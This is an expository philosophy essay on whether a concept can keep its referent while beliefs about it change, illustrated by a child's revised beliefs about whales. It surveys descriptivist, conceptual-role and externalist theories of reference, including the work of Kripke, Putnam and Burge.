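# Can a concept keep its referent while the information stored about it changes? Teleosemantic and externalist accounts

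## The question: changed beliefs, same subject

A concept is whatever in a person's mind enables her to think about a particular thing, stuff, kind or property, such as Aristotle, gold, cats or the colour red. Its referent is what she uses it to think about. General concepts also have an extension, which is everything they are true of. The extension of the concept of cats is all cats, including those nobody has ever seen. Words have referents and extensions too. People store a lot of information with each concept, some of it false, and they add to it, lose some of it and correct it. Philosophers of mind and language ask what makes a concept the concept of one thing and not another, and whether its referent can stay the same while that information changes.

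Suppose that Joan, who is six, has learned the word "whale" from a picture book. She believes that whales are enormous fish that live in the sea and have gills. By the age of twelve, she has kept only the beliefs that whales are enormous and live in the sea. She now also believes that they are warm-blooded mammals that breathe air and suckle their young.

Most people would say that Joan has learned something about whales by replacing her false beliefs about them with true ones. But the animal that best fits her early beliefs is the whale shark, which is enormous, lives in the sea, has gills and is a fish. If her concept was about whatever best fitted the information she had stored, then at six she was thinking about whale sharks, and quite accurately. At some point before she was twelve, her concept came to be about whales instead. On this view, she never corrected a mistake about whales,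 because she had not been thinking about whales when she supposedly made it.

When Joan stops calling whales fish, the word that has changed meaning may be "fish" rather than "whale". Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1972), thought neither had. He held that a biologist who denies that whales are fish "simply corrects the layman", and that we need not suppose the two have different concepts of fish. Joseph LaPorte disputes this in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). He argues that scientists often find that the samples people have called by one term belong to several kinds at once, any of which the term might name. They then refine its use in a way nobody could have foreseen when it was coined. LaPorte considers "Whales are mammals, not fish" a truth that scientists stipulated. John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, doubts that biologists could correct ordinary speakers on this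 point, since he does not think "fish" is a scientific term. People have used it for almost any animal that lives in water, as "starfish" and "shellfish" still show, and he concludes that whales were fish until educated speakers stopped calling them that. He also mentions a nineteenth-century New York court case over whether a tax on fish oil covered whale oil.

If Dupré is right, a child who uses "fish" in the old, broad sense has no mistake to correct in that entry. The belief about gills is a safer example, because whales have no gills and the dispute over "fish" does not affect the word "gills". The main example is therefore the change from "whales have gills" to "whales do not have gills".

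### Why a common referent matters

Those two sentences contradict each other only if "whales" refers to the same animals in both. If Joan's word was about whale sharks at six and about whales at twelve, both of her beliefs were true when she held them, and the second gives her no reason to think she was ever wrong. Whether a belief is true depends on its content (what it represents as being the case) as well as on the state of the world, so a change of content can turn a false belief into a true one without anyone learning anything.

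Philosophers have worked through the consequences most thoroughly in the debate over meaning holism. Holists hold that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so that changing one changes the rest. Many hold this view because they identify a word's meaning with all the beliefs a person would use it to express, or with all the inferences she would draw with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) collects the objections, several of which come from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. If every belief about whales contributes to what Joan means by "whale", then she cannot, strictly speaking, change her mind about whether they have gills, because there is no single proposition that she first accepts and later rejects. Nor can she disagree with her younger brother, who still believes that whales have gills, because the proposition he affirms is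 not the one she denies.

Strict holism undermines even ordinary reasoning. Joan has believed since she was six that whales live in the sea. At twelve she learns that they breathe air, and she infers that they must keep coming up to the surface. Her inference is sound if the old belief and the new one are about the same animals. Under strict holism it fails, because the new conclusion changes what "whale" means and so no longer follows from premises in which the word had its earlier meaning.

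Many holists reply that similarity of meaning is enough. They say that what Joan means at twelve is not quite what she meant at six, but is close enough for us to speak loosely of a change of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two difficulties for this reply. First, people's beliefs about a thing are often not similar. For example, someone who has never been to Omaha may share hardly any beliefs about the city with someone who grew up there. Second, it is hard to define similarity without assuming sameness of meaning. To count "whales live in the sea" as a belief that Joan has kept, we have to suppose that she still means the same by "sea", and a strict holist cannot grant that either. Joan's case is also awkward for the reply because so few of her beliefs that distinguish whales from other sea creatures have survived.

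Other holists divide meaning in two. A word's "narrow" meaning is something like its role in a person's reasoning, and its "wide" meaning concerns what it refers to. Joan's narrow meaning has changed a great deal, but her wide meaning may not have. If it has not, her two beliefs about gills contradict each other and she was wrong the first time. This recovers everything that seemed lost, but only by assuming a stable referent. Fodor and Lepore asked what ties the two kinds of meaning together, and why a word could not have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four. Anyone who wants to explain Joan's change of mind by a shared referent must also explain what fixes that referent.

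The same question comes up wherever people's views change a great deal. Philosophers of science discuss it as incommensurability. As LaPorte describes that position, the words of a science change their meanings as its theories change, so earlier and later scientists who seem to disagree are really talking about different things. This threatens the ordinary view that science progresses by replacing a worse theory of something with a better theory of the same thing. Developmental psychologists have raised the question about children's concepts. Ruth Millikan's *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) quotes the psychologist Frank Keil, who wondered how anyone could be sure of still talking about the same concept if all concepts are relative to theories. It also quotes Fodor's remark that if children and adults had different kinds of concepts for the same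 terms, they would have to "misunderstand each other essentially". In ethics, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) discuss the question as one of topic continuity. Their example is John Rawls, who changed his views about justice during his life. We naturally take both his earlier and his later views to be about justice.

### Vehicle, information, disposition and referent

Someone who says that Joan's concept of whales has changed might mean that any of several things has changed. Four are worth distinguishing, because any of them might stay the same while others change.

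A vehicle is the physical state that carries a content. The vehicle of a printed sentence is ink on paper. The vehicle of a thought is presumably some pattern of brain activity, although Ruth Millikan, in *Unicepts* (2025), thinks we know far too little about the brain to guess at the details. Vehicles and contents can vary separately. Copying a sentence from a page onto a blackboard changes its vehicle but not its content. Conversely, if Dupré has the history right, the word "fish" kept its spelling while speakers narrowed what they applied it to.

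Philosophers often picture a concept as a file that holds a person's information about a thing. François Recanati, in a 2025 abstract for SoPhA, the French society for analytic philosophy, identifies concepts with mental files that persist while their contents change, and he argues that we should distinguish files by their origin, not by their contents at a given time. Nicholas Shea, at the same meeting, drew a similar distinction between the representation a person uses in active thinking and the stored information it gives her access to. The picture helps with Joan, who seems to have kept one file open from six to twelve. But it does not settle what the file is about. A folder marked "whale" can stay in the same drawer for years while papers on one animal are replaced by papers on another.

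The most obvious change in Joan's case is in her stored information, which includes misinformation, such as the gills. This information makes up much of what Millikan calls a person's conception of a thing, which consists of the person's ways of identifying it and their beliefs and expectations about it. Shea observes in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'* that people's ways of conceiving the world are often idiosyncratic. Two people's conceptions can differ widely while, on the face of it, they are still thinking of the same thing.

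In *Reply to Nick Shea*, Millikan illustrates the reverse situation, in which the information is the same and the referent is different. Bing meets Tweedledee, Bang meets Tweedledum, and each remembers about his man exactly what the other remembers about his. Millikan holds that Bing's memories are nonetheless about Tweedledee and Bang's about Tweedledum, because of where the information came from. A philosopher who thinks that stored information fixes the referent would ask whether the memories really match, since Bing and Bang could each add that his man is the one he himself met.

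Joan's disposition to apply the concept, meaning which things she would call whales if she came across them, also changes. At six she would have called a whale shark a whale. At twelve she looks for a blowhole and a tail that beats up and down, so she can tell the two apart. Dispositions often change because beliefs do, but they can also change without any change in belief. If Joan's eyesight fails when she is old, she will start to mistake distant boats for whales, though her beliefs about what whales are like may be the same as before.

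If the extension of a person's word were whatever she is disposed to apply it to, she could hardly ever misapply it. Whale sharks would have belonged to the extension of Joan's word at six, and she would have been right to call one a whale. Millikan recounts that when her mother was three, the girl's father came home clean-shaven one night, and she insisted that he was her Uncle Albert. For that moment the child was disposed to call her father by her uncle's name, but it does not seem to follow that the name, as she used it, referred to her father. Millikan (2000), in *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, adds that the child was wrong by her own standards and not merely by those of the adults in the room.

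Joan has kept the word and, as far as anyone can tell, the file, but she has replaced most of the information in it and would now sort animals differently. Whether the file referred to whales from the beginning is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about which facts decide it.

### Three families of answer

Descriptivists hold that a concept refers to whatever fits, or best fits, the information its owner associates with it. On this view, whether Joan changed the subject between the ages of six and twelve depends on which of her beliefs count towards the fit, and on whether the same animals fitted those beliefs at both ages.

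Other philosophers explain reference by causal history, the community or causal laws, which are partly outside the thinker's head or in the past. On these accounts, Joan may have been thinking about whales all along because her word traces back to other people's dealings with whales, because she defers to speakers who know more than she does, or because whales stand in the right lawful relation to her concept.

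Teleosemantic theories make content depend on function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Their defenders use the difference between working properly and malfunctioning to explain the difference between representing correctly and misrepresenting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes. On such a view, Joan's concept was about whales when she was six if its function was already to keep track of whales, even if she was doing that badly.

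## Views on which stored information fixes the referent

Joan can talk about whales when none are nearby, and about Napoleon, whom nobody alive has met, even though she can't point to either. An obvious explanation is that she knows things about them, and each word refers to whatever fits that knowledge. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke makes a strong case for this explanation before rejecting it. If someone asked him whom he meant by "Napoleon", he would say that Napoleon was emperor of the French in the early nineteenth century and lost at Waterloo, and only one man fits that description. Kripke also concedes that John Stuart Mill, who held that a name stands for its bearer and has no descriptive meaning, seems to give no account of how a name gets its bearer.

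### One description or a cluster

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell both held that an ordinary name functions as a definite description, which is a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". Russell's example, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, is Bismarck. Someone who never met him might think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Other people will use other descriptions, and the same person may use different ones at different times. Russell argued that this doesn't matter as long as every description fits the same man, because people who say that Bismarck was an astute diplomat are then either all right or all wrong. Frege likewise thought that speakers could harmlessly attach different descriptions to "Aristotle" in everyday speech, provided the referent stayed the same.

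So these philosophers thought that some information could change without changing the referent. On the single-description view, the referent changes only when a person replaces her description with one that fits something else. She can change all her other beliefs about Bismarck and still be thinking of him. It is difficult to say which description has this special status. Kripke notes that a speaker who knows many things about Aristotle may be unable to choose one. If she chose "the man who taught Alexander", it would become trivial that Aristotle taught Alexander, although historians could discover that he did not.

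Many philosophers therefore moved from one description to a cluster of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that by "Moses" he might mean someone who did much of what the Bible says Moses did, without having decided how much. Kripke turned this idea into explicit theses. Every property that a speaker believes the thing to have helps fix the referent, and some properties may count more than others. If exactly one thing has a weighted majority of these properties, that thing is the referent. Otherwise, the name does not refer.

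Suppose that Joan's cluster at age six contains four weighted properties. She believes that whales are enormous (weight 2), live in the sea (2), have gills (3) and are cold-blooded (3). Suppose also that whales and whale sharks are the only candidates, and that the referent must be the only kind to score six or more out of ten. Between the ages of six and twelve, Joan corrects her beliefs one at a time.

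| Joan's beliefs about whales | Whale sharks score | Whales score | Referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| enormous, in the sea, gills, cold-blooded | 10 | 4 | whale sharks |
| enormous, in the sea, breathe air, cold-blooded | 7 | 7 | none |
| enormous, in the sea, breathe air, warm-blooded | 4 | 10 | whales |

Joan's first correction leaves the word with no referent, and it refers to whales only after the second. If breathing counted for five and blood for one, the first correction alone would change the referent from whale sharks to whales. Other changes in belief would leave the referent the same. If Joan had decided at six that whales live in lakes, whale sharks would still have scored eight and whales two. Kripke gives a more extreme example, in which a person's beliefs about Walter Scott are more nearly true of Salvador Dalí. On the cluster theory, that person's use of the name "Walter Scott"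 refers to Dalí.

Philosophers usually credit the cluster view to John Searle's paper "Proper Names" (1958). Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that Searle did not hold this view and instead treated the descriptions as presuppositions behind the use of a name. The passage that critics usually quote requires only that Aristotle have some of the properties people commonly attribute to him. That requirement would be too weak to fix the referent of Joan's word, since whales and whale sharks both have some of the properties in her cluster at every stage.

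Zvolenszky also sets out the objection that cluster theorists need a principled way to decide which beliefs count towards fixing the referent. A scholar knows Aristotle's works line by line, while a student may remember him as the philosopher she kept calling "Aristid" in an exam. Peter Strawson proposed asking the members of a community which facts about the bearer they find salient, and pooling the most frequent answers. On this proposal, the referent of Joan's word at six would depend on what adults believe, so the word would be about whales from the start and her own corrections would not affect it. But the community's word could still change its referent, just as Joan's does in the table, if most members once believed that whales had gills and later stopped believing it.

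### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

Psychologists who study concepts have mostly asked how people sort things into categories. In her 1998 article, Millikan argues that they nonetheless took descriptivism for granted, assuming that something in the thinker's mind (a list of properties, a prototype, a set of remembered examples) determines what falls under the concept. She borrows a list of five accounts from the psychologist Komatsu, and each implies a different view of which changes in stored information would change the referent.

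On the classical account, a concept is a definition, and its extension changes only if the person changes the definition. On the family-resemblance account, no single property is necessary, and a thing belongs to the category if it is enough like the typical member. This is close to Kripke's weighted vote. If Joan changes her mind about what is typical of whales, or about how much each property counts, the boundary of the category moves. On the exemplar account, she compares new animals with ones she remembers, so a single whale shark stored as a whale could bring others into the category. On the schema account, a concept is a more organised body of expectations, and its extension would change with them. On the explanation-based account, a concept includes beliefs about why a kind's properties go together, so a change in those beliefs could change the concept.

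Millikan supports her charge with quotations, including one in which Ward and Becker equate a category's extension with the items that the learner considers to be members. A psychologist might reply that "extension" here is only a convenient name for how people sort and implies no theory of reference. Descriptivism is also plainly right about the categories in many of the older experiments, where people learned imaginary kinds that the experimenters had defined by arbitrary lists of properties, because only the list could make something a member of such a kind. Whales are different, because they would resemble one another, and differ from whale sharks, even if nobody had ever classified them.

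Keil favoured the explanation-based account, which gives rise to the worry about theory change mentioned earlier, that he could find no precise method for telling when a new theory had replaced one concept with another. He agreed with Smith and colleagues' 1985 suggestion that one can trace a concept's descent because some properties of the theory stay fixed while others change. Joan kept her beliefs that whales are enormous and that they live in the sea. Both descriptions are equally true of whale sharks, so this continuity does not show that she was thinking of whales at six.

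### Conceptual roles

In conceptual-role semantics, the meaning of a representation depends on everything a thinker does with it, including her beliefs about the thing represented. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines this meaning as the representation's role in perception, thought and decision-making, including the effects it would have in circumstances that never arise. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* names Block, Robert Brandom and Gilbert Harman among the main proponents. In its example from logic, a mental symbol means "and" if a thinker who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept their combination, and if she accepts each of them when she accepts the combination.

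The approach also suits scientific terms that people can only learn together. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" by using them to solve problems, not from definitions in words outside that group. He adds that this explains why modern scientists cannot understand the phlogiston theory of burning until they learn to use its terms roughly as eighteenth-century chemists did.

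Someone who stopped inferring P from "P and Q" would fairly clearly have changed what they mean by "and", but there is no such obvious test for "whale". Block calls the approach a framework more than a theory, because its proponents disagree about which interactions between thoughts make up a role and whether mistaken inferences count. He also asks whether there is any way to distinguish correcting an old practice from changing to a new one, which is what we would need to know about Joan.

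### What these views explain

If someone had taken Joan to an aquarium when she was six and asked her to find a whale, she would have looked for something huge with gills and might well have stopped at the shark tank. Her stored information explains this behavior, and would explain it equally well if she had learned the word "whale" in some other way. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommended his approach for this sort of explanation, as a semantics relevant to the foundations of cognitive science.

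Stored information also seems to explain how someone can learn something from being told that Clark Kent is Superman, since she has different beliefs under the two names. It is disputed whether every version of the theory can explain this, and *Searle on proper names* (1971) argues that Searle's cannot. A cluster theorist can also explain denials of existence. If Moses never existed, the statement "Moses did not exist" is not about anybody, but the theorist can take it to mean that nobody did enough of what the Bible says Moses did. Kripke warns that some of these explanations depend on a strong form of the theory, on which the descriptions give the meaning of the name. They may not be available to a philosopher who uses the descriptions only to pick out the referent.

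### The stability objection

The earlier discussion of holism described what follows if all of a person's beliefs contribute to what her words mean. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out how conceptual-role theorists end up there. With the last two steps spelled out for Joan, the argument goes like this:

1. The inferences that a person draws with a word make up at least part of its meaning.
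2. There is no principled distinction between the inferences that do this and the ones that do not.
3. So all of them do.
4. Any new belief about whales allows Joan to draw new inferences, so any new belief changes what she means by "whale".
5. No two people have all the same beliefs, and neither does one person at two different times. So no two people mean the same by "whale", and Joan never means the same by it for long.

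The third step is the weak point. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge that it is a slippery-slope argument, and the lack of a sharp line between inferences that count and inferences that don't is a poor reason to conclude that they all count. Fodor and Lepore also think the argument fails for another reason, which is more damaging to conceptual-role theories. People understand new phrases because the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its words and the way they are put together. But someone can think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking that cows or brown things in general are. She infers danger from "brown cow" but not from either word alone, so the phrase's role doesn't come from the roles of its words in the way that its meaning comes from their meanings.

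A conceptual-role theorist could respond by counting only analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone. If there are such inferences, the second step of the argument is false. If there are none, Fodor and Lepore say, then meaning is not a matter of inferential role and the first step is false. Holism follows in neither case. Block thinks a holist can respond differently, by including in the role of "cow" all the inferences people draw from phrases that contain it, such as the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous". Meanings then combine without difficulty, but every new belief still changes them.

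The stability objection concerns meaning, and meaning can change without the referent changing. As Russell saw, many different clusters of descriptions can pick out the same animal. Joan could have changed her mind about where whales live without changing which animal best fit her cluster. The more serious problem for descriptivists is that, on their view, the referent is most likely to change when someone corrects an important mistake, which is when we most want to say that she was wrong about the same thing all along.

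### Privileged links

One reply is that only some beliefs or inferences fix the referent, so the rest can change freely. Traditionally, these are the analytic ones, but W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Fodor and Lepore add that it is circular to explain meaning by the inferences that hold because of meaning. They accept that the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is analytic, because it depends only on the structure of the phrase. That reason does not apply to the inference from "cow" to "animal", or to any inference from "whale".

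Block denies that the privileged inferences have to be analytic. Christopher Peacocke chooses the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without further reason, and Paul Horwich chooses the regularities of use that explain all the others. These proposals may well answer the charge of circularity, but they do not give Joan a stable referent. She keeps her belief that whales live in the sea throughout, but it fits far too many animals to fix the referent. Her belief that whales have gills may explain much of how she uses the word at six, but she later gives it up.

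Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, doubt that any belief is safe from revision in the way this reply needs. They note that a sceptic can deny that Emmanuel Macron is president of France, or even that he is a human being, and still seem to be disagreeing with everybody else about Macron. On their view, two thoughts involve the same concept because of how the mind links them when it stores and retrieves information, and the beliefs need not match. They admit that people can be wrong about whether they are thinking of the same subject. The example therefore shows that we do not treat any particular belief about Macron as essential, but it does not settle whether the sceptic really is thinking of him.

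### Similarity of content

Paul Churchland replies by replacing sameness of content with similarity. He pictures concepts as positions in a many-dimensional space. In his simplified example, each dimension stands for a feature of faces, and faces that people perceive as alike lie close together. A new belief would usually move a concept only slightly, so Joan's concept at one age could be close to her concept at the next.

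Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue first that similarity of meaning cannot replace identity of meaning. If "is dead" meant only something similar to being dead, "Nixon is dead" might have been true while Nixon was in a coma. Explanations of action would also fail, because someone who wants a diamond will not be content with an imitation, even a very similar one. The same problem arises in Joan's case. Whales and whale sharks are alike in several respects, and the concepts of them may be near neighbours, but "whales have gills" is false and "whale sharks have gills" is true.

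Their second argument is that nobody has explained how to measure similarity between people whose spaces have different dimensions. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, and Churchland's model does not determine how much this affects the similarity of our concepts. Fodor and Lepore also object to comparing only the dimensions that two people share. They imagine someone whose concept of a rock matches yours for hardness, colour and weight, but who also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. It is far from obvious that the two of you have similar concepts of a rock.

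Churchland answered with a mathematical method for comparing neural networks of different sizes by the shapes of their activity patterns. Fodor and Lepore object that this measures how alike two brain states are, and that he would need a further argument to show that similar brain states have similar contents. Researchers have since developed many competing measures, but *Mind over metrics*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, reports no settled answer to what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues studied one of the most popular measures, representational similarity analysis, which has produced contradictory results, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with artificial networks. They showed that the contradictions could come from mistaken inferences about the mechanisms behind the scores. Even a perfect measure of this sort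 would not determine the referent, since representations of different things can have the same structure, just as maps of two different islands can have the same shape.

Fodor and Lepore also question where the dimensions get their own meanings. They take Churchland to say that a dimension stands for redness because of its causal connection with red things. They ask why, in that case, a causal connection with dogs could not make the concept of a dog about dogs, regardless of its position in the space.

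### Two factors, and causal links inside the description

Two-factor theorists, who separate a word's internal role (its narrow meaning) from an external factor (its wide meaning), accept something like this view for the external factor. Block illustrates the division with the sentence "I am ill". When two people say it, both follow the rule that "I" refers to the speaker, but they are talking about different people. Fodor and Lepore object that nothing links the two factors. Block replies that anyone who accepts both inferential roles and truth conditions must ask which can go with which, whether or not they regard them as two parts of meaning.

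That seems fair, but in the two-factor theory the external factor fixes the referent, not the stored information. A causal theory or a theory based on functions would have to supply that factor. Harman's version has only one factor, a role that includes a thinker's dealings with things around her. Block notes that this role covers much of what a two-factor theorist puts into the external factor. So Harman's version also relies on facts that Joan has not stored.

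Causal descriptivists try to keep the referent fixed by stored information by including the causal link in the description. Suppose Joan believes that whales are the animals that the people who taught her the word call "whales", and this belief has a weight of six in her cluster, while the other four have a weight of one each. Whales then win the vote at every stage, by eight to four at the beginning and ten to two at the end, so all her mistakes about gills and blood were mistakes about whales.

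Kripke limits this strategy by requiring that an account of reference not be circular. The properties that count toward fixing the referent must not depend on the reference they are meant to explain. He thought William Kneale broke this rule by proposing that "Socrates" means the individual called "Socrates". Joan's description is better because it relies on other people's use of the word. But her teachers may have borrowed the word in the same way, and if everyone had borrowed it from someone else, it would refer to nothing, so somebody must have attached it to whales by other means.

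Millikan complains that psychologists have often misread Kripke and Putnam as causal descriptivists. Neither claimed that a description in the user's mind, such as "whoever was originally baptised with this name", fixes the referent of a name. Causal descriptivism differs from their view when a person is wrong about where she got a word. Suppose Joan learned "whale" from a book about whales but now believes she learned it from her uncle, who has always used it for whale sharks. Her word is now about whale sharks if her description of the source fixes the referent, but about whales if the actual source does. A causal descriptivist can switch to a description that Joan could hardly get wrong, such as "whatever kind my use of this word comes from". Probably few six-year-olds believe anything like this. If Joan does, the description picks out whales only because her use of the word actually comes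 from them.

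## Views on which causal history, community or causal law fixes the referent

Joan learned the word "whale" from a picture book. The book's author had learned it from other people, and the word goes back to people who had dealt with whales. Externalists explain reference partly by outside facts like these. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying "We're all externalists now", but externalists disagree about which outside facts matter. Some point to the history of a word, some to the people a speaker relies on, and others to causal laws or to the channels through which information reaches the thinker. On all of these views, Joan can be wrong about much of what she believes about whales and still be thinking about whales.

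### Names and their histories

Kripke's case against descriptivism in *Naming and Necessity* begins with people who know too little about someone to describe him uniquely. Most people who have heard of Cicero think of him as a famous Roman orator, and they don't suppose there was only one. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may be able to say only that he was a physicist or something, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time. Kripke thinks this person still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Other people have a description that fits only one man, but they rely on his name to give it. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, and when asked what that is, they say it is Einstein's theory.

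People's beliefs about someone can also be true of somebody else instead. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and got the credit. Kripke judges that these people are still talking about Gödel and are wrong about what he did. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's information, they would be talking about Schmidt. Surveys have since found that not everyone shares Kripke's judgement. Kripke thought such mistakes were common in real life. For example, many people know Giuseppe Peano as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first.

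Sometimes the information associated with a name fits nobody. Kripke reports that biblical scholars generally believe the prophet Jonah existed but regard the story of the fish, and even his mission to Nineveh, as legend. They can hold both views only if "Jonah" refers to a man whom the story misdescribes.

A descriptivist might reply that people use "Gödel" to mean the man whom most people credit with the theorem. Kripke answers with a variation on the Peano case, in which most people have learned to credit Dedekind with the axioms but one speaker hasn't. The reply implies that this speaker's "Peano" now refers to Dedekind, although he seems only to have an outdated belief about Peano. If everyone uses the name this way, the reply also breaks Kripke's rule against circular accounts of reference.

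Another reply is that "Gödel" sometimes does refer to Schmidt, for example when a logician remarks that Gödel used a certain kind of argument at one step of the proof. Kripke compares this to seeing Jones in the distance, mistaking him for Smith and saying that Smith is raking the leaves. The speaker is in a sense talking about Jones, but "Smith" is still Smith's name. The three-year-old who called her clean-shaven father Uncle Albert made the same sort of mistake.

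In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and use the name when they talk to their friends. As Kamp (2022) describes the theory in *The Links of Causal Chains*, the first users have a convenient label for the thing and then pass on their command of it to others. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to Feynman without remembering who first mentioned him. The name's referent depends on the actual chain, together with an intention at each link. Kripke thinks that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If someone hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, his use of it is causally connected to the emperor but does not refer to him.

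Stored information can still matter when a name is introduced. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of certain others. If so, a description fixed the name's referent. People who learned the name later could refer to Neptune without knowing that description, even if they believed all sorts of other things about the planet. Kripke thinks that the person who introduces a name is more often already acquainted with the thing and can point to it.

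Kripke insisted that he was offering a better picture of reference, not a theory, and some of his own examples show what the picture leaves out. There may be a causal chain from children's use of "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but he doubts that the children are referring to the saint. He also imagines a teacher who tells her class that George Smith squared the circle, using her neighbour's name because it is the first one that occurs to her. Kripke isn't sure that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour. Gareth Evans added the case of "Madagascar", a name whose referent changed although its users meant to keep the same one. Kripke also takes for granted speakers' intention to keep the same reference. His account explains how reference passes from one person to another, but he admits that it does not explain reference in terms of anything else.

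### Kinds, samples and experts

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), explains how a word for a kind can apply to things that no speaker has come across. Suppose I point to a glass and say "this is water". On Putnam's account, I am defining water as whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass. I am also assuming that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people around me call "water", and if it turns out to contain gin, I will withdraw the definition. Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and scientists may take a very long time to find out whether they do.

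In Putnam's best-known thought experiment, Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures it looks, tastes and quenches thirst just as water does, and English speakers there call it "water". In 1750, before either planet had developed chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same beliefs about what they called "water", and we may suppose that they had the same feelings and inner speech too. Putnam holds that Oscar's word nonetheless applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, just as those words did in 1950. If he is right, chemists found out what water was without changing what the word "water" applied to.

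Philosophers before Putnam had assumed that understanding a word is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. If both were true, Oscar and his Twin Earth double could not be in the same psychological state and have words with different extensions. Putnam kept the second assumption and rejected the first, concluding that meanings "just ain't in the head". Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's double could not be an exact physical copy of him. Putnam avoids this problem in another version, where Twin Earth's "aluminum" pots are really molybdenum and only metallurgists can tell the difference.

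Putnam's discussion of gold is closer to Joan's case, because it concerns what happens when people's ways of identifying a thing improve. He supposes that a piece of metal, X, passed every test for gold available to Archimedes but fails a modern one. Putnam thinks Archimedes would have been wrong to call X gold. On the view he opposes, Archimedes would have been right, because the Greek word for gold applied to whatever passed the tests of the day. Putnam defends judging Archimedes by a theory he had never heard of on the grounds that we could have shown him experiments. If X had separated into two metals when melted, for example, Archimedes could have seen that it behaved unlike his other gold and begun to doubt that it was gold.

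This is a good reply if Archimedes wanted his word to apply to things that shared an underlying nature. It would not have persuaded somebody who used the word for anything yellow, heavy and shiny. Putnam accepts that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, and that the impure liquid in Lake Michigan counts as water for some purposes but not others. Samples also may not share a single nature. "Jade" applies to two chemically different minerals, and the samples of some diseases have turned out to share only their symptoms. So a sample can determine an extension only if something settles which of the kinds it belongs to matters. Philosophers call this difficulty the qua problem.

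Other people's knowledge also helps fix the referent. Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and not to beeches. He explains this by the division of linguistic labour. Many people need the word "gold" because they buy gold, wear it or worry about its price, but only a few need to be able to test for it, and the rest can rely on them. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

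Putnam does give stored information a role. Speakers associate a word with a stereotype, a conventional idea of what members of the kind are like, which their community expects them to know. The stereotypical tiger has stripes. A man who knows only that tigers are physical objects might point to a snowball and ask whether it is a tiger. Putnam says that this man has not acquired the word, although it still applies to tigers when he uses it. Competence with the word requires knowing the stereotype, but the stereotype need not be accurate. Putnam thinks we could even discover that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars, and we would then say that cats had turned out not to be animals. Jerrold Katz thought we should instead say that there were no cats.

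At six, Joan would probably pass Putnam's test of competence, since she knows that whales are enormous and live in the sea. Her word would apply to whales because of the animals her community had encountered and the people who could identify them. But Putnam adds that we would not give a person's word its standard extension if he misused it badly enough. He does not explain how badly Joan would have to misuse "whale" before it stopped being a word for whales.

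### A false belief inside a shared concept

Putnam's example concerns the extensions of words, and leaves open whether Oscar and his double had the same thoughts. Burge (1979) argues in *Individualism and the mental* that other people's use of words affects the content of thoughts too. His example does not depend on hidden chemical structure.

A man has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

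Burge then asks us to imagine that the man has lived a physically identical life in a community that uses "arthritis" differently. He has the same diseases, pains and inner speech, and has heard and said the same words up to the moment when he reports his fear. But doctors and dictionaries in this community also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that here the man has no beliefs about arthritis. He could not have acquired the concept, because he has not picked up a word for arthritis from anyone around him. His belief about his thigh has a different content and could well be true.

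In the original situation, the man has a false belief about arthritis and corrects it while still thinking about the same disease. Much the same seems to happen when Joan learns that whales don't have gills. The man's mistake is not minor, since it concerns the word's dictionary definition.

One objection is that the man never had the doctor's concept. On this view, his own concept covered ailments of both joints and thighs, so his belief was true and the doctor only taught him how other people use the word. If so, he should have gone on believing that the same disease had reached his thigh, and asked only what to call it. Instead, he gives up his belief and wonders what else the problem could be. This is good evidence about this patient, but Burge stipulated his reaction. A patient who insisted that he had always used "arthritis" in his own way would be a harder case.

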